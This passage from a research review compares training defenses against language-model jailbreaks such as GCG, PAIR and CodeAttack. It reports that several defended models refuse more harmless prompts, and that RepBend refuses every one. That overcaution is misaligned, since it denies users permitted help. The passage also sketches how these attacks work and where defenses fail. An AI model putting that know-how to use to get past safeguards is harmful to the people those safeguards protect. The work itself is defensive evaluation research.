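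HARC hardly improved resistance to CodeAttack. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC can only strengthen a signal that is already there, and code disguises produce almost none in the prompt. Adding preference training lowered the CodeAttack score to 0.060 on Llama, but the model then refused 19.5% of the harmless prompts in CoCoNot. On Qwen, it lowered the CodeAttack score to 0.190 but raised the PAIR score from 0.140 to 0.350. These results fit the idea that readable attacks exploit more than one fault. Training a model to act on its existing representation of harm helps against some of these attacks, but disguises that hide the harm require different training.

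The method also worked on larger models. The average score fell from 0.618 to 0.064 on Llama-3.1-70B and from 0.523 to 0.148 on Qwen2.5-72B. But the larger models refused more harmless prompts after training. On CoCoNot, their refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 7.4% for Llama and from 2.7% to 14.8% for Qwen.

HARC's experiments didn't include gibberish prompts, so they can't show whether its protection carries over to them. There is some reason to expect it would, because a gibberish suffix weakens refusal without hiding the harm in the request, and HARC is meant to strengthen the link between harm and refusal. But a stronger link might not help if the suffix keeps the harmfulness signal from reaching the template tokens.

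### Training a model to reason about the rules

Some developers train models to reason about safety rules before they answer, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-20b. The reported success rates against that model are 4.0% for GCG and 23% for poems, which may reflect a difference between the two kinds of attack.

This is weak evidence because the two figures come from different studies, which used different requests and judges. There is also no version of the model without the safety reasoning to compare it with, so the reasoning could have helped equally against both kinds of prompt if the model was more vulnerable to poems to begin with.

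### What carries over

The table lists the methods that researchers tested against PAIR, and includes GCG results where they tested against both. The figures for HARC are rescaled ratings, and the others are success rates.

| Method and model | What the training used | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2, compared with Zephyr-7B | GCG attacks | 69.5% → 5.5% | 58.8% → 48.0% |
| Plain refusal training, Llama-3-8B | No attacks | 19.7% → 3.9% | 8.9% → 14.3% |
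| Latent adversarial training, Llama-3-8B | Altered embeddings and activations | 19.7% → 0.9% | 8.9% → 3.3% |
| Circuit breakers, Mistral-7B | Harmful answers | 88.7% → 11.2% | 69.5% → 23.3% |
| Circuit breakers, Llama-3-8B | Harmful answers | 44.5% → 2.5% | 18.7% → 7.5% |
| HARC, Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful requests with refusals | Not tested | 0.470 → 0.060 |
| HARC, Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful requests with refusals | Not tested | 0.748 → 0.140 |

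Wherever researchers tested both attacks, GCG's success rate fell by a larger proportion than PAIR's. Among the methods that helped against both, training on GCG gave the most uneven protection. Methods that change the model's internal states cut GCG's success rate by 87% to 95% and PAIR's by 60% to 66%. We would roughly expect this protection against both if the two kinds of attack start differently but converge inside the model, since a change near where they converge should affect both. Training on recoveries produced the same pattern on Gemma, but on Llama 2 it helped more against readable attacks.

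However, GCG may just be easier to stop. It has to find an exact string, and it fails if the search stalls. On R2D2, GCG's loss stayed high no matter how long the search ran, but this doesn't prove that no effective suffix exists. PAIR doesn't depend on gradients and can switch to a new pretext when one fails. Some of the difference between the columns may therefore reflect how the attacks search rather than which weakness they exploit.

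### How far to trust the results

Fixed test attacks can make a defense look better than it is. Plain refusal training made PAIR slightly more successful in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests but cut its score to a tenth in Chua and colleagues' tests. The two groups used different models and judges, and their versions of the attack also differed. Chua and colleagues took their prompts from each attack's public release and describe them as static, so PAIR apparently had no chance to revise its prompts against the trained model. Defenses often do much worse against adaptive attacks than in their first evaluations. Schwinn (2024) reached a 100% success rate on the circuit-breaker models in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, but that test assumed access that a chat user doesn't have, so the models may still resist ordinary text attacks.

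A model can also score well against attacks by refusing everything. Chua and colleagues tested RepBend, another method that changes a model's internal states. On Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered the average score for the four readable attacks to 0.019, compared with 0.133 for HARC, but the model refused every harmless prompt in both test sets. Without the tests on harmless prompts, RepBend would have looked like proof that one kind of training can stop every readable attack.

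Results from one model may also not hold on another. When Chua and colleagues trained circuit breakers into Llama-3.1-8B, PAIR's score fell from 0.470 to 0.117. On Qwen2.5-7B, it fell only from 0.748 to 0.515, and DeepInception's score didn't fall, even after the researchers adjusted the settings for that model. Most of these training experiments used small models, with at most 9 billion parameters.

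The biggest gap in the evidence is that none of these studies trained a model only on readable attacks and then tested it on gibberish. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, for example, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense requests but tested it only on other past-tense requests. An experiment that did test this would need a control model given only plain refusal training. That training alone stopped most GCG attacks on Llama-3-8B, so a drop in GCG's success after training on rewritten requests would be weak evidence of protection unless it was clearly larger than the drop in the control.
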